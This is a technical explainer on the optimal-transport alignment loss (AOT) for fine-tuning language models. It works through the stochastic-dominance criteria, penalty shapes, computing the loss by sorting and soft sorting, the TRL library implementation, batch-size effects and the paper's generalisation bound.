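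Leshno and Levy proposed the best-known version in 2002. Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, write it with quantiles. Let $D$ be the hinge integral, or total shortfall of $U$, and let $S$ be the total surplus:

$$D=\int_0^1\big(Q_V(p)-Q_U(p)\big)_+dp,\qquad S=\int_0^1\big(Q_U(p)-Q_V(p)\big)_+dp.$$

$U$ almost dominates $V$ at level $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, if $D\le\gamma S$. At $\gamma=0$ this is ordinary dominance. At $\gamma=1$ it only requires the mean of $U$ to be at least that of $V$, because $S-D$ is the difference in means. In the example, $D$ is 1 and $S$ is 3, so almost dominance holds for any $\gamma$ of at least 1/3.

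Ordinary dominance requires the agreement of everyone who prefers more to less. Almost dominance at level $\gamma$ requires only the agreement of people whose utility has a slope between $\gamma$ and 1 everywhere. When $\gamma = 1/3$, one extra unit is never worth more than three times as much to these people at one point of the scale as at another, and all of them like $U$ at least as well as $V$. Someone who cares only about shortfalls below zero has a utility with slope 0 above zero, so their objection no longer counts.

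del Barrio and colleagues use squares instead. Their index is the integral of the squared hinge divided by the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two distributions, and it runs from 0, when $U$ dominates $V$, to 1, when $V$ dominates $U$. The example has an index of $9/(9+9+36)=1/6$. Squaring has a cost when there are more than two distributions to rank. As Müller and Wiesel point out, a fixed threshold on a ratio of squared costs need not be transitive, so $A$ can pass against $B$ and $B$ against $C$ while $A$ fails against $C$. Leshno and Levy's criterion does not have this defect.

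Both criteria normalise the violation, while the AOT losses do not. If every log-ratio shrinks to a tenth of its size, the hinge integral also falls to a tenth, but $D/S$ and the squared index stay the same. A model trained on the unnormalised violation could therefore lower its loss by moving back towards the reference policy. The slope at zero in the AOT penalties counteracts this, but a low loss still does not necessarily mean a low degree of violation, so the ratios are more informative for judging a trained model.

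They are also easier to test than exact dominance. Del Barrio and colleagues recall that no test for establishing exact dominance from samples is more powerful than one that ignores the data and declares dominance at random with probability equal to the permitted error rate. This is because a tiny amount of probability far down the lower tail of $U$ is enough to break dominance, and a finite sample may include no draws from that region. A plot of sample quantiles therefore cannot establish that a fine-tuned model's chosen log-ratios dominate the rejected ones.

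Data can support the claim that the index is below a threshold. In one simulation, del Barrio and colleagues compared a normal distribution with mean 0.697 and standard deviation 1.5 with a standard normal one. The wider distribution has lower values than the standard normal at the lowest 8 percent of quantiles, but its index is only 0.01. With 1,000 draws from each distribution, they concluded in 93 percent of runs that the index was below 0.05. This fell to 32 percent with 100 draws from each.

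### The comparison of loss types

Melnyk and colleagues trained AOT with the logistic, squared hinge and least-squares penalties and scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval. They report that the logistic loss did best, "all using β = 0.01". The formulas give reason to doubt that this comparison was fair, because the logistic loss multiplies the gap by β, while the other two penalties subtract the gap from β. The printed code shows the same difference between the logistic loss, which takes the log-sigmoid of β times the gap, and the squared hinge, which squares the positive part of β minus the gap. It has no least-squares branch, so for that loss the only evidence is the formula.

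At beta 0.01, the three penalties and their derivatives are as follows.

| Penalty | Gap −2 | Gap 0 | Gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared hinge with margin | 4.0401 (−4.02) | 0.0001 (−0.02) | 0 (0) |
| Logistic | 0.7032 (−0.00505) | 0.6931 (−0.00500) | 0.6832 (−0.00495) |
| Least squares | 4.0401 (−4.02) | 0.0001 (−0.02) | 3.9601 (+3.98) |

The squared hinge stops penalising a quantile once its gap reaches 0.01. In the unpaired variant, a model could satisfy it by making every chosen response 1 percent more probable, relative to its own starting probability, and leaving the rejected ones unchanged. The derivative of the logistic loss is almost the same at a gap of 2 as at 0, and it halves only at a gap of $\log(3)/0.01$, about 110. That is roughly ten thousand times the gap at which the squared hinge stops. For scale, Melnyk and colleagues plot their models' margins on an axis from −1,000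 to 1,000.

Least squares fares worst because, with a target of 0.01, it penalises a gap of 2 in the right direction nearly as much as a gap of 2 in the wrong one. The loss is then almost exactly the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two distributions, so minimising it keeps them close. In the paired variant, the loss is lowest when the distribution of margins matches the reference policy's, shifted up by 0.01.

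The different sizes of the derivatives probably matter less. Melnyk and colleagues trained with a version of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a loss with small derivatives can still change the model at a normal pace. Rescaling does not change the gap at which a penalty's gradient reaches zero or changes sign. A model trained with the squared hinge may not stay close to the reference policy either, because updates can overshoot and new batches can contain new violations.

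Other losses in the same software use a different convention. In the pairwise hinge loss, beta is the reciprocal of the margin, according to the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's language model fine-tuning library. A beta of 0.01 therefore means a margin of 100, which is close to the range in which the logistic loss operates.

The result is still useful to anyone who keeps beta at 0.01, because the logistic loss is the sensible choice at that setting. But it is poor evidence that the logistic shape is better than the others. Melnyk and colleagues varied beta up to about 0.5 in another experiment, but they were comparing AOT with other methods rather than comparing penalties. Even a target gap of 0.5 would be small compared with the gaps that the logistic loss still widens. A fair test would tune beta separately for each penalty and try target gaps in the tens or hundreds for the squared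 hinge and least squares.

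## Computing the loss by sorting

A training step sees only a batch of examples, so each of the two distributions in the loss is a list of $n$ numbers, $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and $v_1,\dots,v_n$. Write $u_{(1)}\le\dots\le u_{(n)}$ for the first list in increasing order, and $v_{(1)}\le\dots\le v_{(n)}$ for the second. Both quantile functions are then step functions with steps of width $1/n$, and the integral becomes an average over ranks:

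$$\int_0^1 h\big(Q_U(p)-Q_V(p)\big)\,dp=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h\big(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)}\big).$$

To compute the loss, one sorts both lists, subtracts entry by entry, applies the penalty $h$ to each difference and averages the results. This formula follows from the definition of a quantile function alone, for any $h$. When $h$ is convex, the loss is also the lowest average penalty over all one-to-one matchings of the two lists, a result from optimal transport, the theory AOT is named after. This helps explain why training can ignore the sorting step when computing gradients.

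### The transport theorem on a line

A coupling of $U$ and $V$ specifies how much of the probability at each value of $U$ goes with each value of $V$. If matching $u$ with $v$ costs $h(u-v)$, the optimal transport problem is to find the coupling $\gamma$ with the lowest average cost. Melnyk and colleagues take the solution from a 2015 textbook by Filippo Santambrogio. For distributions on a line and any convex $h$,

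$$\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\gamma}\big[h(u-v)\big]=\int_0^1 h\big(Q_U(p)-Q_V(p)\big)\,dp,$$

and the coupling that matches equal quantiles attains the minimum. (A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.)

The case of two points contains the main idea. Let $u_1<u_2$ and $v_1<v_2$. Matching equal ranks gives the gaps $u_1-v_1$ and $u_2-v_2$, while the crossed matching gives $a=u_1-v_2$ and $b=u_2-v_1$. Both pairs of gaps have the same sum, but the crossed gaps are further apart. To see this, set

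$$\lambda=\frac{v_2-v_1}{(v_2-v_1)+(u_2-u_1)},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Since $b-a$ is the denominator of $\lambda$,

$$u_1-v_1=(1-\lambda)a+\lambda b,\qquad u_2-v_2=\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b.$$

Convexity gives $h(u_1-v_1)\le(1-\lambda)h(a)+\lambda h(b)$ and $h(u_2-v_2)\le\lambda h(a)+(1-\lambda)h(b)$. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$h(u_1-v_1)+h(u_2-v_2)\le h(a)+h(b).$$

Matching equal ranks therefore never costs more than crossing, and costs strictly less if $h$ is strictly convex.

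For $n$ points, we start from any one-to-one matching and list the $u$'s in increasing order, each with its partner. If the partners are not also in increasing order, some two neighbours have partners in the wrong order. By the two-point case, swapping these partners does not raise the cost, and it leaves one fewer pair out of order. After at most $n(n-1)/2$ swaps the partners are sorted, so the sorted matching has a cost no higher than the original.

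Nguyen gives a similar proof for strictly convex $h$, but also assumes that the gap of the lower pair is smaller than that of the upper pair. That assumption fails when the $u$'s are 0 and 1 and the $v$'s are 0 and 5, since the sorted gaps are then 0 and −4. The conclusion still holds, because it requires only that both sorted gaps lie between the crossed gaps, which are −5 and 1 here.

A coupling may also split an item, for example by matching half of one chosen response with one rejected response and half with another. Every coupling of two equally weighted lists of the same length is a weighted average of one-to-one matchings, by a theorem of Birkhoff. The coupling's cost is the same weighted average of the matchings' costs, so it cannot be lower than the sorted matching's cost. A limiting argument extends the result to continuous distributions.

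Sorting is guaranteed to find the matching with the lowest average loss only if the penalty is convex, which the 0/1 loss is not. Suppose the chosen values are 1 and 3 and the rejected values are 2 and 4. Matching them in sorted order gives gaps of −1 and −1, so dominance fails at every quantile and the average 0/1 loss is 1. Matching 1 with 4 and 3 with 2 gives gaps of −3 and 1, which lowers the average loss to 1/2. Sorting still computes the share of quantiles in violation, but not the lowest average 0/1 loss over all matchings. The other penalties from the previous section are all convex, and the logistic and least-squares penalties are strictly convex.

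When the lists have unequal lengths, the weight of some values must be split between matches. Suppose there are two chosen values, 1 and 5, with weight 1/2 each, and three rejected values, 0, 2 and 4, with weight 1/3 each. The north-west corner rule starts from the lowest values and matches as much weight as possible before moving up either list. It matches 1 with 0 at weight 1/3, 1 with 2 at weight 1/6, 5 with 2 at weight 1/6, and 5 with 4 at weight 1/3. For lists of length $n$ and $m$, the rule creates at most $n+m-1$ matches. AOT doesn't need this rule because it draws equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses.

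In more than one dimension, solving a transport problem generally requires a table of the cost of every possible match. In one dimension, sorting solves it in a number of steps proportional to $n\log n$ and, as Nguyen points out, needs no such table. Sorting a batch of a few dozen responses takes negligible computation compared with running the language model.

### The two algorithms

Algorithm 1 in the AOT paper trains the unpaired variant. Each iteration has six steps.

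1. Draw $b$ chosen responses with their prompts from the chosen collection, and $b$ rejected responses with theirs from the rejected collection.
2. Run the trained model and the reference policy on all $2b$ examples. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model predicts one at a time.
3. Subtract the reference log-probability from the trained one to get each log-ratio. The chosen log-ratios form the list $u$ and the rejected ones the list $v$.
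4. Sort each list separately and subtract, which gives the gaps $u_{(i)}-v_{(i)}$.
5. Apply the penalty to each gap and average. The printed algorithm uses the logistic penalty.
6. Compute the gradient of this average by backpropagation and update the trained model.

For the paired variant, Algorithm 2 draws $b$ triples of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. It puts the trained model's margins in $u$ and the reference policy's margins in $v$, then proceeds in the same way. Gradients flow only through $u$, because the reference margins are constants. The algorithm still has to sort $v$ for every batch, because each batch contains different triples.

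Both variants use the same four groups of log-probabilities as DPO, so Melnyk and colleagues could add AOT as two extra branches in an existing DPO loss function. The variants differ from DPO in which log-probabilities they subtract first and in their use of sorting.

### One batch by hand

Suppose a batch has four prompts, with beta at 0.1. The chosen responses have log-ratios of 3, −1, 6 and 0, and the corresponding rejected responses have 1, 2, −2 and −4. Sorting each set gives −1, 0, 3, 6 for the chosen responses and −4, −2, 1, 2 for the rejected ones.

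| Rank | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Gap | Penalty | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 (prompt 2) | −4 (prompt 4) | 3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0 (prompt 4) | −2 (prompt 3) | 2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3 (prompt 1) | 1 (prompt 1) | 2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 6 (prompt 3) | 2 (prompt 2) | 4 | 0.513 | 0.40 |

The average penalty is about 0.566, compared with about 0.584 on this batch for DPO, which keeps the original pairs. Every gap is positive, so the chosen log-ratios dominate the rejected ones. For prompt 2, however, the rejected response has a higher log-ratio (2) than the chosen one (−1). The sorted loss compares the −1 with the −4 from prompt 4, and the 2 with the 6 from prompt 3, so it never compares the two responses to prompt 2 with each other.

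The last column is $\sigma(-\beta x)$, where $x$ is the gap in that row. Multiplied by $\beta/4$, it gives how strongly the loss pushes the row's chosen log-ratio up and its rejected log-ratio down. The rejected response to prompt 2 gets the weakest push in the batch, although it is the only rejected response that ranks above the chosen response to its own prompt.

The paired variant also needs the reference margins. Suppose they are −5, 2, 0 and 1. A trained margin is the reference margin plus the difference between the two log-ratios, so the trained margins are −3, −1, 8 and 5. After sorting, the two lists are −3, −1, 5, 8 and −5, 0, 1, 2, with gaps of 2, −1, 4 and 6 and an average penalty of about 0.573. Dominance fails at the second rank, so this is another model that meets the unpaired requirement but not the paired one.

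### Gradients with the ranking held fixed

Sorting looks like an obstacle to gradient descent, because a ranking changes in jumps. Melnyk and colleagues sort first and then differentiate as if the resulting matching were fixed:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h'\big(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)}\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta u_{(i)}-\nabla_\theta v_{(i)}\big).$$

The formula has no term for how the matching changes with the model, and the transport theorem explains why. Let $C_\tau(\theta)$ be the cost when the matching $\tau$ stays fixed, so that $L(\theta)$ is the smallest $C_\tau(\theta)$ over all matchings. If one matching $\tau$ has a strictly lower cost than all the others at the current $\theta$, it still has the lowest cost after a small enough change in $\theta$, because there are finitely many matchings and their costs vary continuously. $L$ and $C_\tau$ are therefore equal near the current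 $\theta$ and have the same gradient there. This is an instance of the envelope theorem: to first order, a minimum over some choice changes with a parameter as if the minimizing choice were fixed.

This conclusion also follows without transport. If no two entries in the same list are equal, a small change in the model does not affect either ranking, so the sorted formula is an ordinary smooth function.

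The gradient jumps when one response overtakes another in the sorted order. In the worked batch, suppose the chosen log-ratio on prompt 4 rises from 0 towards 3, the value for prompt 1. Just below 3, it is still paired with the rejected log-ratio of −2, so the gap is 5 and the push is 0.38. Just above 3, it is paired with the rejected log-ratio of 1, so the gap is 2 and the push rises to 0.45. The push on prompt 1's chosen response falls at the same point. The loss is continuous but has a kink there. Melnyk and colleagues compare this to the ReLU, a common neural network component that also has a kink and that gradient descent handles without difficulty.

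Exact ties are rare during training, with one important exception. Before the first update every log-ratio is zero, so in the unpaired variant all matchings tie. But all the gaps are zero as well, so $h'$ has the same value at every rank and the gradient is

$$h'(0)\left(\frac1n\sum_i\nabla_\theta u_i-\frac1n\sum_i\nabla_\theta v_i\right),$$

whichever order the sorting routine returns. The first step therefore raises the average chosen log-ratio relative to the average rejected one, and the ranking begins to matter only once the log-ratios differ.

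A response's partner depends on which other responses are in the batch, so the average gradient over many small batches generally differs from the gradient of the loss on the full distributions. Melnyk and colleagues prove that this bias disappears as the batch grows, assuming that $h'$ does not change too fast, that the log-ratios and their gradients are bounded, and that both distributions have densities. They replace each response's partner in the batch with the one it would have in the full distribution, which gives an unbiased average, and then show that the error from this replacement goes to zero. The density assumption fails before the first update, when all log-ratios are equal, but the gradient does not depend on the matching then.

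### Soft sorting

By the envelope argument, a hard sort with the ranking held fixed gives the full gradient wherever the best matching is unique. Melnyk and colleagues still see a drawback in the fixed ranking, because the gradient depends on the model through the sorted values but not through the sorting routine. Both algorithms therefore have an option for soft sorting, which replaces the ranking with a smooth approximation. This changes the loss to smooth its kinks rather than correcting an error in the gradient.

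The AOT paper describes one soft-sorting method in its text and uses another in its code. The method in the text adds an entropy term to a transport problem and solves it with the Sinkhorn algorithm. The entropy term favours spreading each match over several items, so each entry of the output is a weighted average of the whole list. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the weights by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a table until both have the right sums. The printed code instead calls `torchsort`, which implements a method published by Blondel and colleagues in 2020 that doesn't use Sinkhorn iterations.

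The library's default method takes all reorderings of a list, along with their weighted averages, and picks the point closest to the evenly spaced list $1/\epsilon,\,2/\epsilon,\dots,n/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the regularisation strength. The code sets $\epsilon=0.1$, so the steps are 10.

If neighbouring entries of the sorted list are at most $1/\epsilon$ apart, soft sorting returns exactly the hard-sorted list. To prove this, let $c_i=i/\epsilon-u_{(i)}$, the difference between the target and the sorted list. Each step in $i$ adds $1/\epsilon$ and subtracts at most $1/\epsilon$, so $c_i$ never decreases. By a swap argument like the earlier one, $\sum_i c_iy_i$ is then largest, among all reorderings $y$ of the list, when $y$ is in increasing order. Moving from the sorted list towards any other point in the set therefore cannot reduce the distance to the target. In the worked batch,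 neighbouring values differ by at most 3, so soft sorting would give the same result as hard sorting.

If all neighbouring values are more than $1/\epsilon$ apart, soft sorting returns an evenly spaced list with steps of $1/\epsilon$ and the same mean as the original. Every point in the set has the same sum, so none can be closer to the target than the target shifted to that mean. The shifted list is in the set because it is less spread out than the original. When this happens to both lists, they have identical spacing, and the gap at every rank is the difference between their means.

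Soft sorting can hide a violation of dominance. Suppose the chosen values are 0 and 30 and the rejected values are 5 and 15. The hard-sorted gaps are −5 and 15, so dominance fails at the lower rank. Soft sorting turns the chosen list into 10 and 20 and leaves the rejected list unchanged. Both gaps become 5, the difference in means, so the violation disappears from the loss.

Melnyk and colleagues plot a wide range of margins, so neighbouring values in their batches could plausibly differ by more than 10, at least for the paired variant and in the tails, where values are sparse. A larger $\epsilon$ would make the problem worse, and a smaller one would bring soft sorting closer to hard sorting.

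Melnyk and colleagues compared both kinds of sorting on Merlinite-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, using AlpacaEval with Llama3-70B as the judge.

| Variant | Soft sorting | Hard sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Paired AOT | 44.3 | 43.8 |
| Unpaired AOT | 48.4 | 49.2 |

The differences are small and have opposite signs. Over four separate runs, the standard deviation was 1.48 for the paired variant and 0.35 for the unpaired one. The paired difference of 0.5 is well within one standard deviation. The unpaired difference of 0.8 is larger than one standard deviation, but the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and four runs give only a rough estimate of that. On the six other benchmarks, soft and hard sorting differed by at most 0.8 points.

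Soft and hard sorting may have scored about the same because the values in a batch were close enough for both to give nearly the same loss, in which case the ablation compared almost identical methods. Or soft sorting may have replaced many of the quantile gaps with something nearer to a difference in means, in which case comparing quantile by quantile contributed little to the score. Measuring the distances between neighbouring values in a few training batches would show which explanation is right. The same question applies to the main runs, which apparently used soft sorting, since the soft-sorting scores are identical to those in the main results for Merlinite-7B. Hard sorting is the better default because it is simpler, optimises the stated loss exactly and scored about as well.

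### The implementation in TRL

Most users will encounter AOT in Hugging Face's TRL library. As of August 2026, the library's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists `aot` for the paired variant and `aot_unpaired` for the unpaired one among the supported losses. It also recommends large batches on each GPU.

In the September 2025 version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, `aot` already meant the paired variant, but the unpaired variant was called `aot_pair`. Only the unpaired option has since been renamed. Its old name conflicted with the AOT paper, whose printed code uses `AOT_pair` for the paired variant. A user who copied that name in lower case into the 2025 library would have trained the unpaired variant without any error message. Experiments from that period that report only the option's name need checking against the library's definition.

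The trainer requires a preference dataset in which every row has a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, even for `aot_unpaired`, which Hugging Face describes as being for unpaired data. UltraFeedback Binarized fits this format, but BeaverTails and HelpSteer, which have one response per prompt, do not. Because a row cannot combine responses to different prompts, using such data would require changing how the trainer loads and batches it. For BCO, another loss in the same list, the documentation recommends a separate trainer for unpaired data, but it names none for AOT.

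This weakens the practical case for the method, because using unpaired data is one of AOT's main advantages over DPO. It also makes the library's unpaired variant slightly different from Algorithm 1, which draws chosen and rejected responses from separate collections. In the trainer, the chosen and rejected responses in a batch answer the same prompts. This gives the two lists the same mix of easy and hard questions, which is probably an improvement when pairs are available.

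Neither AOT option works with the trainer's `use_weighting` setting, which weights each preference pair by how probable its responses are under the current model. This is probably because each weight applies to a single pair, but after sorting, a gap may involve responses to two different prompts.

The trainer also computes its standard metrics from pairs. It logs the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, and the average within-pair difference in log-ratio, multiplied by beta. For the worked batch these would be 75 percent and 0.275, and a user could not tell from either figure that the chosen log-ratios dominate the rejected ones. To monitor dominance during training, a user has to collect the log-ratios (or, for the paired variant, the margins) from a held-out set, sort them and inspect the gaps.

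## Batch size and the statistical guarantee

The dominance requirement compares two whole distributions, but each training step sorts only the examples in one batch. Melnyk and colleagues trained on eight H100 GPUs, whose memory limited them to 35 samples per GPU. The size of these batches determines which loss training minimises, and can make that loss the same as DPO's.

### One sort per GPU

The eight GPUs together hold up to 280 samples per step, which could be sorted as one list of 280 or eight separate lists of 35. The printed code of Melnyk and colleagues sorts the log-probabilities it receives and has no step that gathers values from other GPUs, so it sorts eight separate lists unless the gathering happens elsewhere in the trainer. Other evidence also suggests separate lists. Melnyk and colleagues measure batch size per GPU, and Hugging Face advises AOT users to raise the batch size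 per GPU rather than the total.

Averaging gradients over eight GPUs therefore makes each update less noisy but doesn't increase the number of values sorted together. The same is true of gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before updating the model.

Pooling across GPUs would add little overhead. With the matching held fixed, the gradient for a response depends on the rest of the batch only through the value of its partner, so each GPU would need the values of all 560 log-ratios in the step but no gradients from other GPUs. In the paired variant, one could also compute all the reference margins before training and compare the trained margins with the quantiles of the whole dataset.

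### From DPO to the full loss

With paired data and one pair per GPU, there is nothing to sort. The gap is $s_\theta(x,y_+)-s_\theta(x,y_-)$ in the unpaired variant and $m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}}$ in the paired one, and the two are equal. With the logistic penalty, both variants are then exactly DPO, regardless of the number of GPUs. A user whose model is so large that only one pair fits on each GPU is therefore running DPO, even if the configuration selects AOT.

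With a convex penalty, increasing the batch size can lower the expected loss below DPO's but never raises it. Leaving out each pair in turn from a batch of $n+1$ pairs gives $n+1$ smaller batches, each with its own sorted matching. Every value appears in $n$ of these batches, so the average of their matchings weights all chosen values equally and all rejected values equally. This average is therefore a coupling of the two lists in the larger batch, and its average penalty equals the average loss of the smaller batches. Because the penalty is convex, no coupling has a lower average penalty than the sorted one, so the loss on the larger batch is at most the average loss of the smaller batches. Taking expectations gives the result for the expected loss.

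The same argument works for the full distributions. The average of the sorted matchings over all random batches is a coupling of the two distributions, so the expected batch loss is never below the full-population loss. In the earlier example with four prompts and beta at 0.1, the unpaired variant has the following losses for each batch size, averaged over every way of picking that many of the four prompts.

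| Prompts sorted together | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.584 |
| 2 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.569 |
| 4 | 0.566 |

Convexity matters here because sorted pairing can give a higher loss than random pairing when the loss is not convex, as with the 0/1 loss. In the earlier example with chosen values 1 and 3 and rejected values 2 and 4, the 0/1 loss is 1 under sorted pairing but averages only 3/4 under random pairing.

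How quickly the batch loss approaches its limit depends on the distributions. Suppose that $U$ and $V$ are both uniform over the same range of width $w$, and that the draws are independent. Their quantiles are equal, so the true squared distance is zero. The $i$-th smallest of $n$ draws has variance $w^2\,i(n+1-i)/[(n+1)^2(n+2)]$. Doubling this for the two lists and averaging over the ranks gives

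$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)}\big)^2\right]=\frac{w^2}{3(n+1)}.$$

This is $w^2/6$ for a batch of one and $w^2/108$ for a batch of 35, so sorting 35 examples removes about 94 percent of the spurious distance. Pooling all 280 would remove more than 99 percent. By this measure a batch of 35 is already quite good.

The approximation is weakest in the tails. About 70 percent of batches of 35 contain no chosen response from the lowest 1 percent of the distribution, compared with 6 percent of batches of 280. When a batch of 35 does contain one, it is paired with the lowest rejected value in the batch, which lies on average near the 2.8 percent quantile, so the violation looks larger than it is. This matters because the case for using dominance rather than a comparison of means rests largely on the lower tail.

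### Larger batches in the experiments

Melnyk and colleagues report that AOT's AlpacaEval score, as judged by Llama3-70B-Instruct, rose with the number of samples per GPU. They say they expected this because more samples strengthen the effect of stochastic dominance, and cite their Corollary 1 in support.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not separate it from other effects of batch size. Changing the batch size also changes the noise in each gradient and, unless something compensates, the number of updates. Without gradient accumulation, one pass over 60,000 pairs takes about 214 updates at 35 pairs per GPU and 1,500 at five. These changes could affect training with any loss, including DPO, and Melnyk and colleagues describe no DPO runs at matching batch sizes. A cleaner test would keep 280 pairs in every update and vary only how many go into each sort, from one (DPO)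 to all 280, so that any difference in score would come from the matching.

The citation of Corollary 1 is also misplaced, because $n$ in that result is the dataset size. The formal result about batches is Theorem 4, on the vanishing bias of the batch gradient.

Melnyk and colleagues split the gradient into a part for the chosen responses and a part for the rejected ones. They bound the error in the first part by the product of three quantities: how fast the derivative $h'$ can change, the largest gradient of a log-ratio, and the distance between the quantile functions of two independent samples from $V$. They cite a theorem showing that this distance tends to zero, but give no rate.

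For the logistic penalty, $h'$ changes at a rate of at most $\beta^2/4$. In the uniform example, where the log-ratios are spread evenly over a range of width $w$, the expected error in each part is therefore at most $\beta^2w/(4\sqrt{3(n+1)})$ times the largest gradient. At beta 0.01, with 35 samples and a range of 100, this is about 5 percent of the weight of $\beta/2$ that the loss gives each response's gradient at the start of training. With a range of 1,000, it is about 48 percent. The approximation gets worse as training spreads the log-ratios, so whether 35 samples are enough depends on how far they have spread.

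### The violation as a game

Theorem 2 concerns how well dominance on a dataset carries over to the population it came from. If $\hat\theta_n$ minimises the unpaired AOT loss on $n$ chosen and $n$ rejected examples, the theorem bounds its violation of dominance on that population, $\varepsilon(\hat\theta_n)$.

The proof does not use sorting. It uses the dual of the transport problem, which replaces the search for the cheapest coupling with a search for two functions. Let $\varphi$ and $\psi$ satisfy $\varphi(u)+\psi(v)\le h(u-v)$ for all $u$ and $v$. Averaging this inequality over any coupling shows that $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(U)]+\mathbb{E}[\psi(V)]$ cannot exceed the coupling's cost. Every such pair of functions, called potentials, thus gives a lower bound on the violation, and the duality theorem guarantees that the best pair attains it:

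$$\varepsilon(\theta)=\sup_{\varphi,\psi}\;\mathbb{E}[\varphi(U)]+\mathbb{E}[\psi(V)].$$

(Melnyk and colleagues print a minus sign before the second term, which does not fit their definition of that potential. The slip does not affect the bound, because their measure of complexity treats a function and its negative alike.)

For the plain hinge, the potentials can be read as utility functions. The violation is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[g(V)]-\mathbb{E}[g(U)]$ over all nondecreasing functions $g$ with slope at most 1. Each $g$ is a possible utility function, so solving the dual finds the person who would lose the most expected utility by getting $U$ instead of $V$. In the earlier example, where $U$ has the values −3, 4 and 8 and $V$ has 0, 1 and 2, that person has utility $\min(x,0)$ and loses 1, which equals the hinge integral.

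Minimising the violation is therefore a game between the policy, which lowers it, and an opponent, which chooses potentials to raise it. Generative adversarial networks have the same structure and train a second network as the opponent. AOT needs no second network, because sorting gives the value of the opponent's best reply directly.

### The bound and the idea of its proof

The theorem relies on three main assumptions.

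- The penalty $h$ is convex, takes values between 0 and some $R$, and has a slope of at most $L$.
- Every log-ratio lies between $-M$ and $M$. Melnyk and colleagues suggest enforcing this by clamping the model's outputs.
- The policies have $d_\theta$ parameters confined to a ball of radius $r_0$, and the gradient of a log-ratio never exceeds $L'$.

The second assumption is easy to satisfy but can make $M$ very large. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so if each token's contribution is bounded, the log-ratio is too, but its bound grows with the length of the response.

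Let $\theta^*$ be the best policy for the whole population. Theorem 2 then has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon(\hat\theta_n)\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon(\theta^*)+A_n+B_n.$$

The term $\varepsilon(\theta^*)$ is the violation that would remain with unlimited data. $A_n$ is the error from estimating a transport cost from samples when the policy is fixed at $\theta^*$, and $B_n$ is the extra cost of having chosen the policy using the same samples. Both are sums of Rademacher complexities. For a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ and data points $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$, this is

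$$\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(Z_i)\right|,$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It measures how closely the best function in the class can follow coin flips. A class that can follow noise can also fit accidents of the sample.

Write $\varepsilon_n$ for the violation on the sample. The proof starts from the identity

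$$\varepsilon(\hat\theta_n)-\varepsilon(\theta^*)=\big[\varepsilon(\hat\theta_n)-\varepsilon_n(\hat\theta_n)\big]+\big[\varepsilon_n(\hat\theta_n)-\varepsilon_n(\theta^*)\big]+\big[\varepsilon_n(\theta^*)-\varepsilon(\theta^*)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\theta_n$ has the lowest loss on the sample. In the last bracket the policy is fixed, so we only need to bound the gap between a potential's sample average and its true average, for all potentials at once, which gives $A_n$. In the first bracket the policy depends on the sample, so the bound must hold for all policies as well as all potentials, which gives $B_n$.

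To find the rate, Melnyk and colleagues count how many functions it takes to approximate every member of a class to within $\delta$. For potentials on an interval, the logarithm of this number grows like $1/\delta$. Dudley's entropy integral, a standard result, bounds the Rademacher complexity by $1/\sqrt n$ times the integral of the square root of that logarithm. Since $1/\sqrt\delta$ has a finite integral near zero, $A_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. This argument relies on reducing each response to one number. For potentials in $d$ dimensions, the logarithm would grow like $1/\delta^d$ under the same assumptions, and the integral would be infinite when $d \ge 2$, so the argument would no longer give the rate.

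For the policies, the logarithm grows like $d_\theta\log(1/\delta)$, so $B_n$ also shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Corollary 1 combines the results to bound the expected excess violation by a constant divided by $\sqrt n$, so four times as much data halves the bound. For the squared hinge without a margin, the corollary also shows that $\varepsilon(\theta^*)$ is zero if some policy in the class achieves dominance, so the violation itself tends to zero.

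Theorem 3 gives the same rate for the paired variant. The policy complexity enters once rather than twice, because the reference margins do not depend on the trained model.

### The size of the constant

The constant in Corollary 1 hides the number of parameters. In the proof, the policies contribute

$$\frac{\sqrt{32}}{\sqrt n}\int_0^R\sqrt{d_\theta\,\log\frac{2r_0LL'}{\delta}}\;d\delta$$

to the complexity, which grows with $\sqrt{d_\theta}$. Melnyk and colleagues trained with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Ten million trainable parameters is a reasonable illustrative figure for a model of seven billion. With 60,000 examples,

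$$\sqrt{\frac{d_\theta}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{60{,}000}}\approx 12.9.$$

If the logarithmic factor is 1, the expression above is about $73R$. It enters the bound four times, twice each for the chosen and the rejected responses, for a total of about $292R$. The violation can never exceed $R$, the largest value of the penalty, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this scale. This part of the bound alone would need more than five billion examples to fall below $R$. Bounds based on parameter counts are usually too loose to be useful for neural networks, which often generalise much better than such bounds predict. The calculation is therefore not evidence that AOT generalises badly, but if AOT generalises well, the theorem cannot explain why.

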